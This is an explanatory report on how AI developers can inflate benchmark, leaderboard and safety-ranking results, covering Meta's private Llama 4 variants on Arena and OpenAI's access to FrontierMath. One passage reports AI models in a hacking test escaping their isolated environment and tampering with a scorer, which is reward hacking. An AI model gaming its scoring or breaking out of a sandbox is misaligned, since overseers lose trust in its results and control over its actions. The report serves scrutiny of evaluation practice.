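# How AI developers can game benchmarks and safety rankings that compare them with rivals

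## Comparisons of AI developers and the ways a developer can influence them

AI developers publish test results for their models, and outside organisations rank the models and sometimes the developers. Customers, journalists and governments rely on these comparisons because few of them can test a model themselves. Developers therefore have a stake in the results, which they can often influence. A developer can earn a better result by building a better model, or it can change the result without a matching change in the quality that the comparison should measure. "Gaming" here means the second, whether or not it breaks a rule.

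### Four kinds of comparison

The most familiar kind of comparison is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Universities, non-profit institutes, testing firms and the AI developers themselves write and run benchmarks. The evidence is the model's answers, and the developer controls access to the model unless it has released the model for anyone to download. Often the developer also runs the test and reports the score. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) lists the people who use the results: engineers checking their own work, managers choosing a model to deploy, regulators judging whether a system is ready for use, researchers, and journalists describing the state of the field. Some testing firms merge several benchmarks into one number. Artificial Analysis, for example, combines nine evaluations in its Intelligence Index, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking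 Methodology*, and ranks models by the total. A published table that ranks models or companies by score is called a leaderboard.

Voting leaderboards rank models by votes from the public. The best known is Arena, which the research group LMSYS launched in 2023 as Chatbot Arena. It later became a company and was called LMArena for a time. A visitor types a question, two anonymous models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer. There is no answer key, so the ranking measures what visitors prefer. Developers supply the models and are also among the main users of the results. In its April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, Arena promises to share conversation data with developers whose unreleased models it tests, to help them improve those models.

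A company safety ranking grades the developer as an organisation. The non-profit Future of Life Institute publishes one such ranking, the AI Safety Index. Outside experts grade each company's practices using public documents and the company's answers to a questionnaire, so much of the evidence comes from the company itself. The grades are intended for journalists, policymakers and the companies.

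Incident databases collect reports of harms and near-harms in which an AI system played a part. Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database, the longest-running of them, usually with a press article as evidence, and editors decide what to publish. A company's incident record consists of the entries that link its systems to harm, which researchers and policymakers count and cite. A company has less control over this record than over a benchmark score, but because anyone can submit reports, it can submit them about its rivals.

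### What a developer gains from a higher place

Branford and Kraft observe that laboratories receive praise, downloads, citations and public trust when they beat the best previous score. Benchmark results have also caused whole research fields to rise and fall. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) describes a 1987 speech benchmark run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, on which the leading AI methods did no better than simple statistics. The result helped to dry up research funding.

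Google's launch of its model Gemini 4 Carbon in October 2026 is a recent case of advertising by rank. Engadget's *Google's Gemini 4 Carbon promises 'significant leap' in AI coding and cybersecurity* reported that Google's announcement gave the model's score of 59 on the Artificial Analysis index, the highest of any model. Its one-point lead over Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 made a headline in Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026), which added that Carbon's first place on a test of factual reliability "could prove a significant selling point" with governments and institutions. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) noted that Google had opened the model only to selected users, so most readers could not yet try it. It also placed Carbon behind Claude Opus 5.5 on coding and behind several models on office-style knowledge work.

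A developer can also cite a good result as evidence of safety. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 as its most capable and "best-aligned" system, meaning the one that most reliably acts as its developer intends. On an internal test of computer use, the share of misaligned outcomes fell from 18.8% for the previous model to 3.4% for Astra, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*. Because the test is internal, outsiders cannot rerun it to check the result. To its credit, OpenAI also disclosed that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

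It is less clear how much such scores matter inside the companies. Li, Tang and colleagues interviewed five people who build safety benchmarks (*Between Rigor and Reality*, 2026). One, with more than ten years in evaluation, said that a bad score has no clear consequences and that companies often publicise safety benchmarks "as a part of PR campaign". Another saw them as a way to hold developers to account. Those who worked in industry said they based their own safety decisions on other evidence, such as user logs and deliberate attempts to make the system misbehave. Five interviews cannot settle the matter, but they suggest that the audience for a published safety score is mostly outside the company.

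### Where a developer can move a result

*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) lists four factors besides the model itself that affect its score: the software around the model, the effort spent on drawing out its best performance, the sample of tasks, and whether the model had seen the material before. Leaderboards usually publish only the model's name and score, so readers cannot tell how much of the score is due to the model's ability.

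**The model submitted.** The version of a model that earns a score may differ from the one customers get. Arena lets a developer test several unreleased versions at once, under anonymous labels and without a public listing. These versions are called private variants. If the developer later releases the model, Arena marks its score as preliminary until it has enough new votes. Meta's use of private variants of Llama 4 caused a public controversy over the practice in 2025.

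**Contamination** is the presence of test questions, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. Even paraphrases can raise scores. Angulo and colleagues cite an experiment in which training on reworded questions raised a fairly small model to the level of GPT-4, which was far stronger at the time. The usual remedy is a held-out set, which the evaluator keeps from the developers. Angulo and colleagues argue that this closes only one of five routes to an inflated score. The training data may still include the published medical case reports from which an examiner wrote the secret questions. It may run past the event the model has to predict, or contain so many problems of the same pattern that a new one takes little reasoning. The model may also find the answers during the test, in a leftover file or on the web.

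**How the test is run.** The software around a model during a test, called the harness, includes the prompts, tools, memory, time limits and scoring code. On the coding comparison by Artificial Analysis, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 62 inside Anthropic's own coding tool and Carbon scored 59 inside Google's. Because the harnesses also differed, the three-point gap alone doesn't show which model writes better code. Scores also depend on effort, meaning the number of attempts and the computing time. Angulo and colleagues found that 13% of the documents they audited reported this effort, but the figure is rough because the two people classifying the documents often disagreed.

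Whoever scores a comparison has to decide which answers count as right and how much weight each part gets. Carbon led the Artificial Analysis index by one point and came first in four of its nine evaluations, so different weights could easily have put another model on top. Safety tests leave even more room for judgment, because experts disagree about what is harmful. Li and colleagues cite a review of 210 safety benchmarks in which 94% disclosed uncertainty about their own labels.

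**Voters and funding.** A voting leaderboard relies on visitors who have no stake in the outcome, but someone with a stake can pose as one. Some evaluators also take money from the companies they evaluate. Arena sells evaluations to developers that it ranks, and OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, and then advertised its own model's results on it. Such payments don't prove bias, but they give an evaluator a reason to keep the customer happy and may give the customer access that rivals lack.

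**Selective disclosure** means publishing the favourable results and withholding the others, which requires no false statement. Arena reports the results of an unreleased model to its developer privately, and the developer may withdraw the model before the test is complete. The developer also chooses which results to show at a launch. *Google Unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, Claims Strong Cybersecurity Benchmarks*, in The Free Press Journal, noted that the cybersecurity figures were Google's own and that no independent test had yet appeared.

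A developer can influence company rankings and incident databases, which have no test harness or secret questions, through the documents it supplies, the answers it gives, and the reports it files or disputes. It can also work against a rival by voting down the rival's model, reporting the rival's incidents, or publishing a cross-evaluation, which is a test that one developer runs on another's model under conditions the tester chooses.

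### What an Arena score means

The size of a possible distortion is easiest to judge on Arena, because its scores translate into votes. Arena first used Elo, the chess rating system that adjusts a player's rating after every game. It changed to the Bradley–Terry model in December 2023, as LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) explains. Elo gives recent games more weight because chess players improve and decline, but most AI models stay the same. The Bradley–Terry model gives each AI model one fixed strength and finds the strengths that best fit all the votes, counting a tie as half a win and half a loss. The ranking code is open, and LMArena invites anyone to run it on the votes it has released, which are a fraction of the total.

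For two models whose scores differ by d points, the chance that the higher one wins a vote is

P(win) = 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400))

A model with a 40-point lead over another wins about 56% of the votes between them, since 1/(1 + 10^(−40/400)) ≈ 0.557.

Published accounts differ on whether the base in the formula above should be 10 or e (about 2.718). The fitting procedure uses natural logarithms, as the appendix to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) shows, so getting base 10 requires multiplying each raw strength by 400/ln 10, or about 174. *ArtifactArena* (2026), which covers a different leaderboard, does this. Arena, however, has described multiplying by 400 and adding 1000, and *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) accordingly uses e. The percentages below use base 10, which is the chess convention and the version *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives for Chatbot Arena.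 If the base is actually e, a given lead implies an even smaller advantage in win rate.

| Lead in points | Share of votes won, base 10 | Share of votes won, base e |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 51.4% | 50.6% |
| 40 | 55.7% | 52.5% |
| 100 | 64.0% | 56.2% |
| 400 | 90.9% | 73.1% |

A small distortion can give a developer a much better rank, because many models have similar scores. In the last full week of November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led Arena's text ranking with 1527 points, and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 22nd with 1488, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *AI 大模型周榜* (2026). That gap of 39 points is almost exactly the one in the worked case. The model in third place had 1512 points and the one in ninth had 1502, so the ninth-placed model would have drawn level with the third by winning one or two more of every hundred votes.

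### Gaming, reward hacking and measurement error

The same arithmetic shows how easily chance can change a rank. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives a rule of thumb that the standard error of a score is about 400 divided by the square root of the number of votes. At 1,000 votes, the minimum Arena requires to list a model, the standard error is nearly 13 points, more than the gap between third and ninth place. Arena now shows a "rank spread" beside each rank, which gives the best and worst places consistent with the margins of error. In the November table, Carbon led the second-placed model by seven points, but Carbon's margin of error was 10 points either way and the other model's was 5, so their order was uncertain.

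Honest error can also come from a change in who votes or in which rivals a model is compared with. In 2023 LMSYS found that an older version of GPT-4 scored 1201 and its replacement 1152. It considered both of these causes, as well as the simple explanation that users preferred the older version. It then put the older version back online, and after 1,000 new votes that model was still performing well. More data normally reduces error, but a developer that games the ranking by submitting a specially tuned version will keep its advantage however many people vote.

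In reward hacking, the model itself gets a high score by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task. In July 2026, OpenAI models in a test of hacking ability broke out of their isolated test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI first reported that the models had reached an answer key, while independent investigators concluded that the attack was aimed at the scorer. Angulo and colleagues compare the two accounts and distinguish stealing answers from tampering with a scorer because the defences differ. Isolation and transcript review address theft, while better scoring code addresses tampering. They also warn against drawing conclusions about intent from a single event. Nothing in this incident shows that OpenAI wanted a score obtained this way. However, a developer that discovered such a result and still advertised it as ability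 would be gaming the test, even though the model had done the cheating.

### Standards of evidence

Accusations of gaming are common but rarely proven. Branford and Kraft, severe critics of the industry, concede that widespread intentional misconduct is hard or even impossible to prove. Each case below therefore has one of three labels.

"Documented conduct" is an act that the party concerned has acknowledged or that appears in records others can inspect. The developer's motive and the effect on the score need separate evidence, and the act may have been within the rules. An "allegation" is a claim, made by an identifiable person or organisation, that the available records do not confirm or that the accused party disputes.

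A "demonstrated possibility" is an effect that researchers have produced in an experiment or simulation. In *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026), for example, researchers moved models up by as many as 15 places by adding selected prompts to a set of Arena votes. This result shows a weakness in the ranking, but not whether any developer has used it.

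## Meta's private Llama 4 variants on the Arena leaderboard

In March 2025 Meta was about to release Llama 4, a family of language models that anyone can download, and was testing private variants of it on Arena. *The Leaderboard Illusion* identifies 43 of them, 27 on the main leaderboard and 16 on the leaderboard for models that interpret images.

Meta released Llama 4 over the first weekend of April, and a version named Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, which differed from the Maverick that the public could download, took second place on Arena. The Dutch technology site Tweakers reported in *Meta gebruikte aparte versie van Llama 4 om hoog te scoren* that Meta had acknowledged the difference, and that small print beside the benchmark result had already mentioned it. Tweakers added that Arena had no explicit rule against using a separate version.

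Arena responded within days in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog. It said Meta "should have made it clearer" that the experimental model was customised to win human votes, and that Meta's interpretation of Arena's policy did not match what Arena expected from developers. Arena published more than 2,000 of the model's head-to-head results and promised to rank the downloadable version so that readers could compare the two.

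Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that "results were fudged a little bit". The Decoder's report on the interview adds that the team used different models for different benchmarks to improve the numbers. LeCun was a senior insider, but he was also openly critical of the company. He was discussing Llama 4's benchmarks in general, so his remark makes a wider practice more likely, but he did not explain how Meta chose its Arena entry.

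Meta tested many variants before choosing one, which Arena allowed. It also had one version ranked while it released another, so the score did not apply to the model that people downloaded. These two practices should be judged separately.

### How the private testing came to light

*The Leaderboard Illusion* grew out of a complaint by Cohere, an AI developer whose models compete on Arena. Eight of the paper's 13 authors worked there, as they disclose in the paper. In late 2024 they noticed that Arena was showing Cohere's model Aya Expanse to visitors less often than commercial rivals. They asked Arena about it in November and learned that some developers were testing several variants privately. The researchers then assembled about 2 million battles, as Arena calls its two-model comparisons, and audited 243 models from 42 developers, covering January 2024 to April 2025.

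The researchers counted private variants in a narrower set of data, 5,800 battles that they scraped from the site between January and March 2025. They found 27 from Meta, 10 from Google and one from the start-up Reka, but none from academic laboratories. A small sample can miss variants, so the true numbers may be higher. Arena later published a list of errors it saw in the paper, but did not include the count of 27.

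The researchers suspect that the practice began earlier and extended beyond Meta. Google took first place on 14 November 2024, OpenAI took it on the 20th, and Google regained it on the 21st with another version of Gemini. They argue that a developer could hardly build and test a new model within a week, so Google was probably testing several variants at once. This inference from dates is weaker evidence than the scraped battles.

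### Unequal exposure to voters

Developers also collect data from each private variant. A developer that hosts its own model receives every prompt that Arena visitors send to the model. A developer that used a third-party host could request only 20% of the data from its model's battles. When the Cohere researchers went from one variant to three, the share of prompts they collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

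Arena also decides how often each model appears. A model from OpenAI or Google took part in up to 34% of all battles on its busiest day. The maximum was 22% for xAI, 17.9% for Meta and 3.3% for Reka. Over the whole period, OpenAI received an estimated 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%. The 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, together received 29.7%, and 41 models with fully open-source licences received 8.9%.

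Arena objected that open models had 40.9% of the battles by its own statistics, against the 8.8% it attributed to the paper. The figures differ mostly because the lower one leaves out open-weight models such as Llama. Including them brings the paper's total to 38.6%. Arena also said that it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience, and that the largest companies tend to have several of them. That may justify the imbalance, but those companies still collected more data because of it.

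### Why the best of many scores is too high

A measured Arena score consists of the model's true strength plus an error from the particular votes it happened to receive. Suppose a developer submits K variants of equal strength μ, and their measured scores scatter around μ with a standard deviation of s points. A single variant is as likely to score too low as too high. The highest of K scores, however, usually belongs to a variant with a lucky error, and its expected value is

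E[best score] = μ + s × E[max(Z₁, …, Z_K)]

where the Zs are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The last factor is about 0.56 for two variants, 1.54 for ten, 2.0 for 27 and 2.25 for 50. With 27 variants and a spread of 20 points, the developer can expect its best score to be about 40 points too high. Doubling the number of variants would add only five or six points more, because most of the gain comes from the first dozen.

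*The Leaderboard Illusion* makes the same point using the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that each score is based on a representative sample of a competitor's results. A developer that publishes only its highest score violates this assumption, even if every vote is genuine.

The formula treats the whole spread as luck, but variants usually differ in how much voters like them. Suppose the variants' true strengths have a standard deviation of 16 points and the measurement error has a standard deviation of 12. The measured scores then have a standard deviation of 20, since 16² + 12² = 20², and the best of 27 again comes out about 40 points above the average. True differences account for 16²/20², or 64%, of the variance. On average, then, about 26 of the 40 points are real, and the other 14 are luck that would disappear with new votes.

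Arena defends letting developers test several variants. It argues that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model, and that both they and the public gain from the early feedback. This argument is persuasive when the developer releases the winning variant and its customers want the same things as Arena's voters. But Meta released a different version of Llama 4 from the one the voters had preferred.

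### How many points luck was worth

*The Leaderboard Illusion* gives two very different estimates of the gain from luck in its own simulation: about 100 points for ten variants in a summary, and about 50 points for 20 variants in the main text. By the formula above, the first would require a spread of about 65 points and the second about 27. Arena objected that the researchers had chosen the spread arbitrarily, so the result showed nothing about Arena. The inconsistency supports that objection, and neither figure is a sound estimate of Meta's gain.

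The researchers also ran a test on the real leaderboard in March 2025, submitting two identical copies of their model Aya-Vision-8B without telling Arena they were the same. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Arena replied that the margins of error, roughly 20 points either way, overlapped, so the difference was noise. That is correct, but it does not answer the complaint, because a developer that may publish the higher score and drop the lower one benefits from that noise. If the margins are the usual 95% ones, two copies of one model will differ by about 12 points on average.

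A second comparison used two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, both of which had done well in Cohere's internal tests. They scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. The margins of error again overlap slightly, so chance may explain part of the 38-point gap.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) estimated the noise from actual votes by repeatedly resampling 4,676 public Arena battles. The typical model in this sample had only 163 votes, and choosing the best of 27 variants would have gained a developer 45 points from noise alone. But noise shrinks with the square root of the number of votes, so Messing projects a gain of 10 points at 3,464 votes, the median for a model at its launch on Arena. Arena estimates a gain of 11 points for 50 variants with 3,000 votes. Both results imply a spread of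 about five points, a quarter of the spread in the 40-point example.

Both estimates come from parties with a stake in the outcome. Messing formerly worked at Facebook, now Meta, and has accepted a position at Google DeepMind. But the battles are public, so others can repeat the calculation.

Many benchmarks replace human voters with an AI model because human votes are slow and expensive to collect, and the gain can be much larger there. Messing had three AI judges score the same battles, each with five different wordings of the instructions. With one judge and one wording, the best of 27 variants gains 56 points on the small sample and a projected 41 at 3,464 votes per model. Extra battles do little to reduce the gain because the judge's preferences and the effects of the wording are the same in every battle. Averaging over all three judges and all five wordings cuts the projection to 7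 points, slightly less than with human voters. The 56-point figure comes from AI judging, not from Chatbot Arena's ranking by human votes, although Messing's discussion at one point describes it as inflation of Arena scores.

Even 10 points can matter, since 10 points separated third place from ninth in the November 2026 ranking. With only 1,000 votes, Arena's minimum for listing a model, the same scaling gives about 18 points. The researchers had no access to the scores of Meta's private variants, so it is unknown how much Meta gained. If those variants received the usual number of votes, luck added about 10 points, and any larger gain must have come from a version that voters preferred. That would fit Arena's description of the experimental Maverick as a model customised for human preference.

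### Training on Arena's questions

A developer can also use the prompts it collects to prepare for future votes, because visitors often ask the same things. Cohere received 197,217 prompts from Arena between November 2024 and April 2025, and on average about 20% of each month's prompts were duplicates or near-duplicates. Of the prompts from December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January, or 9% counting close paraphrases.

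To measure the benefit, the Cohere researchers trained three versions of a small 7-billion-parameter model on the same budget, taking none, 30% or 70% of the training examples from Arena battles and the rest from Cohere's own collection. They tested each version on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult English prompts from Arena. GPT-4o judged each answer against one from Meta's older Llama 3.1 8B.

| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
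|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, which is the 112% gain the paper highlights. Scores fell slightly on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The extra Arena data had made the model better at Arena-style prompts but not more knowledgeable.

Arena fairly objected that the 112% is not a gain on Arena, because ArenaHard is a fixed set of questions with an AI judge and no human votes. The researchers point out that ArenaHard results have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's, but a correlation across existing models may not hold for a model trained on this kind of prompt. They call their estimate conservative because they did not try to find the best mixture of data. The experiment shows that training on Arena data can raise a model's score on Arena-like questions. The researchers consider it likely that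 developers do this, but they did not observe Meta or anyone else doing it.

### Models that stopped receiving votes

Arena officially listed 47 models as retired, but the researchers found that it had retired 205 of the 243 public models without notice by cutting their share of battles to almost nothing. Retirement affected 87.8% of open-weight models and 89% of open-source ones, compared with 80% of proprietary models. This modest difference adds to the gap in data, because a model without battles collects no prompts.

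Removals can also distort the scores of the models that remain. The Bradley–Terry model can rank two competitors that have never met if both have faced common opponents under similar conditions, but conditions on Arena change over time. English fell from over 80% of prompts in April 2023 to nearly 50% in January 2025, while Russian rose from 1% to 15.7% by December 2024. A model that is good at Russian doesn't benefit from this change if Arena removed it beforehand.

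The researchers illustrated this with a simulation of four models and two kinds of task. Model B beat model D in 90% of battles on the first kind but only 20% on the second. The first 1,000 battles were mostly of the first kind and the next 1,000 mostly of the second. When D dropped out halfway, the final order of the four models changed, and B ranked higher than it should have. The simulation's win rates are extreme, so it shows that such an error can occur but not how large it is on Arena. Arena's policy states that it reweights the votes so that unequal sampling does not bias the scores. Reweighting can correct for how often two models meet, but a model that has dropped out still has no votes on new kinds of question.

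### Arena's reply and its rules today

Arena first replied publicly to the paper by saying that it had designed its policy to stop developers from "just reporting the highest score they received during testing", since it publishes a score only for the model they release. Willison, who quoted the reply, found it disappointing. A developer can test dozens of variants and see their scores before choosing which one to release, so the rule does not prevent the selection that the paper describes.

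In its longer reply, Arena denied favouring large companies. It said that any developer could submit as many variants as capacity allowed, and that it had helped Cohere itself test nine unreleased models since January 2025, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI. It also rejected the charge of an "unstated policy", because its rules on unreleased models had been public since March 2024. But it promised to state explicitly in future that every developer may test multiple variants, which suggests that the existing text had not made this clear and that some developers may not have known they could ask.

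In a 2025 version of its *Chatbot Arena Policy*, since replaced, LMArena explicitly permitted multiple variants and promised a public list of retired models from 15 June. It also promised to share all the votes behind the public leaderboard from 1 July so that outsiders could reproduce it. LMArena had dropped that last commitment by September, when its policy (LMArena, 2025) mentioned only "a fraction of the data".

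Arena had also promised to mark a model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 fresh votes, if its developer had tested more than ten models in parallel. The September policy applied this label to every model with private test votes, but required only "enough" fresh votes instead of 2,000. Fresh votes correct a lucky score only gradually if the old votes stay in the calculation. For example, a score that was 10 points too high after 3,000 test votes would still be 6 points too high after 2,000 new ones.

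By April 2026, Arena had added a rule that a developer seeking a public score before release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model from the leaderboard until it can test it again. Under this rule, Arena would have removed the experimental Maverick. Arena also no longer lets developers stop testing of a public model once it has begun.

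Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, its policy as of late October 2026, keeps both rules. It also drops a clause that had let developers choose a system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, for the test of a public model. But the written confirmation applies only to models that seek a score before release, and private testing continues much as before. The paper had made five recommendations, of which Arena has clearly adopted one:

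| Recommendation in *The Leaderboard Illusion* | Arena's policy in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private variants | Arena shares private results only with the developer, which may withdraw an unreleased model during the test |
| Set a public limit on private variants, such as three at a time | No fixed number; the limit is Arena's capacity |
| Retire equal shares of proprietary, open-weight and open-source models | No quotas; Arena may retire a model for several reasons, such as a newer version or cheaper and better rivals |
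| Give priority to pairs of models whose relative strength is most uncertain | Usually equal chances for all public models, with adjustments for ranking integrity and user experience |
| List every retired model | Arena keeps a public list |

A developer can therefore still test 27 variants and release the one that scores best. The requirement for fresh votes is the main protection against a lucky score, but it doesn't reveal how many variants the developer tried.

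### The consequences for Meta

The consequences for Meta on Arena were a public rebuke and a second entry for the version it had released. Without an explicit rule against the substitution, Arena had little basis for a penalty. Advertising law would instead ask whether the second-place ranking misled people about the model they could download, and whether small print was enough to correct that impression. Arena did not exclude Meta from later rankings, and in autumn 2026 it added Meta's muse-spark-1.3-max to its text and web-development leaderboards, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*.

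## OpenAI's funding of and access to FrontierMath

The dispute over FrontierMath concerns OpenAI, which had paid for the benchmark and could read most of its questions and solutions. FrontierMath is a collection of difficult, unpublished mathematics problems that the research institute Epoch AI announced in November 2024. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. A model answers each problem with a short Python program and gets one point if the result is correct.

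On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced that its reasoning model o3 had scored just over 25% on FrontierMath. Fortune (2025) reported that models such as GPT-4 and Google's Gemini had scored less than 2%. On the same day as OpenAI's announcement, Epoch added a line to its paper thanking OpenAI for its support. Until then, neither organisation had said publicly that OpenAI was involved.

### What OpenAI paid for and what it could see

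OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had access to the problem statements and solutions, except for a planned held-out set of 50 problems for which it would receive only the statements. Epoch may test any company's model on the problems and publish the result, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the questions and answers with others. OpenAI could therefore run the benchmark as often as it liked, while its rivals depended on Epoch to test their models.

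The contract also barred Epoch AI from publicly naming OpenAI without its permission. Epoch asked for permission before the November announcement and received it shortly before o3's launch. Even then, Epoch did not say who owned the problems or who could read them. Those details became public in January 2025, after a contractor on the project published the post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* on the forum LessWrong. The mathematicians who wrote the problems had signed confidentiality agreements, and Epoch had told them not to discuss the problems by email or type them into online editors. Many did not know that an AI developer would receive their work.

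Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch replied under the post that this had been a mistake and that Epoch should have negotiated harder for openness. Epoch had told some mathematicians that an AI laboratory was paying, but not which one. Besiroglu also said that Epoch and OpenAI had "a verbal agreement that these materials will not be used in model training". Several readers asked for the promise in writing. One contributing mathematician doubted that a written promise would help much, because an outsider could hardly check whether OpenAI had kept it, and developers often fail to notice what is in their own training data. Another reader answered that breaking a written promise would at least carry a legal risk if a whistleblower revealed it.

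OpenAI denied using FrontierMath data to guide the development of o3 or its predecessor o1. Besiroglu pointed out that OpenAI employees had publicly called the benchmark "strongly held out", and that a developer also benefits from having a test its model has never seen. Branford and Kraft conclude that the deal "invalidates the very idea of AI evaluation", though their paper offers no evidence that OpenAI trained on the questions. Such training remains an allegation, whereas Epoch has acknowledged the funding, the access and the secrecy.

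### Why o3 scored 25% in one test and 10% in another

Nobody outside OpenAI could check the 25% score when OpenAI announced it. Epoch's lead mathematician, quoted in a comment under the LessWrong post, said that the held-out set was still in development. He said he personally believed the score was legitimate but could not vouch for it.

When OpenAI released o3 to the public in April 2025, Epoch tested it and measured a score of about 10%. The 15-point difference is too large to be chance, since the standard error of the difference is under four points with 180 problems in one test and 290 in the other.

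It still doesn't show that OpenAI trained on the questions, because the two tests differed in several other ways. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said at the launch that o3 exceeded 25% "in aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning the model could use a great deal of computing time on each problem. BusinessGhana reported that the version OpenAI later released used less. OpenAI's December results also included a lower score, which was in line with Epoch's. Epoch said that OpenAI may also have used a better harness, and that it may have tested on an earlier set of 180 problems, whereas Epoch used 290.

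o3 is unlikely to have memorised most of the solutions in training. If it had, it should have scored far above the 25% that OpenAI reported. It should also have scored high in Epoch's test, because it would have remembered many of the solutions there too. A few leaked problems could still have raised its score slightly.

A model's results can depend heavily on the harness. OpenAI reported that o3-mini solved over 32% of FrontierMath problems on the first attempt when prompted to use a Python tool, more than the original figure for the larger o3. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* reports that o3-mini was less impressive in the ordinary chat window, perhaps because it had less time, fewer tries and no such tool.

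### How access helps without copying answers

A developer that promises not to train on the problems can still use them in other ways. While training a model, it saves intermediate versions, called checkpoints, and has to decide which to develop further. If it holds the questions, it can test every checkpoint on them, and can also test new training methods on small models. It can use hundreds of these scores to improve the model, whereas a final score from Epoch only measures how good the model is. Commenters on the LessWrong post considered such testing more valuable than training on the problems.

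Choosing checkpoints this way also inflates the score, for the same reason as choosing among private variants on Arena. Suppose ten checkpoints can each solve 20% of such problems. On a test of 180 problems, each score has a standard error of about three points, so if their errors were independent, the best of the ten scores would be about 4.6 points too high on average. The real figure would be lower because the checkpoints all face the same questions, so their errors are partly shared. Any part of the gain that reflects better mathematical ability is not gaming, though rivals without the questions cannot obtain it in the same way.

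A developer can also write or buy training problems that resemble the test. Branford and Kraft report a widespread suspicion that developers do this for SWE-bench, a coding benchmark, and note that the effect is similar to memorisation. Someone who has read the FrontierMath solutions knows which techniques come up often and could write problems that use them. The solutions could also help a developer check a method for grading each step of a model's reasoning. Neither approach would put test questions in the training data, so a search for copied text would find nothing.

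Finally, a developer can adapt the harness to the questions. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the standard harness allows a model up to a million tokens (words or parts of words) per problem, makes it submit an answer once it has used 660,000, and stops any Python calculation after 30 seconds. A developer that has the questions can find out which limits lower its model's score and relax them in its own tests. More attempts also help. On the hardest problems, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 solved 38% at least once in ten attempts, the same share that the more expensive GPT-5.4 Pro solved in a single run.

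### How many tasks a developer would have to train on

FrontierMath produces a single score for mathematics, but many leaderboards combine results from dozens of tasks. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many of these tasks a developer would need to train on to put a given model in first place. It treats the leaderboard as an election in which each task is a voter who ranks the models as candidates, and training on a task is like bribing that voter to move a candidate up.

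The answer depends on how the leaderboard combines the results. The researchers compared four rules:

- **Arithmetic mean:** the model with the highest average score wins.
- **Median:** the model with the highest middle score wins.
- **Mean win rate:** for each task, the leaderboard calculates the share of models that a given model equals or beats, and then averages these shares.
- **Pairwise majority:** the winner has to equal or beat every rival, taken one at a time, on at least half of the tasks.

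For the arithmetic mean, the cheapest strategy is to start with the tasks on which the model has most to gain. If G₁ is the largest possible gain, G₂ the next largest and so on, the developer needs the smallest number k for which

G₁ + G₂ + … + G_k ≥ m × Δ

where m is the number of tasks and Δ is how far the model's average lies behind the leader's.

An example with invented scores shows why the rule matters. Model C is strong on two tasks and very weak on the third, and its developer wants it to overtake model A.

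| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Model B | 70 | 60 | 70 | 66.7 |
| Model C | 20 | 70 | 75 | 55 |
| Model C after training on task 1 | 100 | 70 | 75 | 81.7 |

C trails A by 25 points on average, so it needs 3 × 25 = 75 more points in total. Training on task 1 can add 80, which is enough for first place under the arithmetic mean. But A would still rank above C under three other rules. A has the higher median (80 against 75), beats C on two of the three tasks (tasks 2 and 3), and has the higher win rate. Leaving out each model's comparison with itself, A beats 83% of its rivals on average and C beats 67%. To overtake A under these three rules, C's developer would have to train on a second task as well.

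Gordienko and colleagues repeated this calculation on two real sets of results. They took each model in turn as the one to promote and assumed that it would score 100% on any task included in its training. The first set, from a public collection of model evaluations called HELM, has results for 22 models on MMLU, which covers 57 subjects. The second, from the Open LLM Leaderboard on Hugging Face, has results for 4,507 models on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 24 reasoning tasks. The table shows the number of tasks needed for the median model.

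| Rule | MMLU, 57 subjects | BIG-Bench Hard, 24 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 16 (28%) | 13 (54%) |
| Median | 23 (40%) | 12 (50%) |
| Pairwise majority | 29 (51%) | 12 (50%) |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 (78%) | 22 (92%) |

Mean win rate was the hardest to manipulate in both cases. However, the medians include many weak models, and a developer with a model near the top would need fewer tasks. On MMLU, 14% of models (three of 22, including the existing leader) could rank first under the arithmetic mean with at most five subjects. Under mean win rate or pairwise majority, only the leader could (5%). The researchers warn that these percentages are very uncertain because the models come from few developers.

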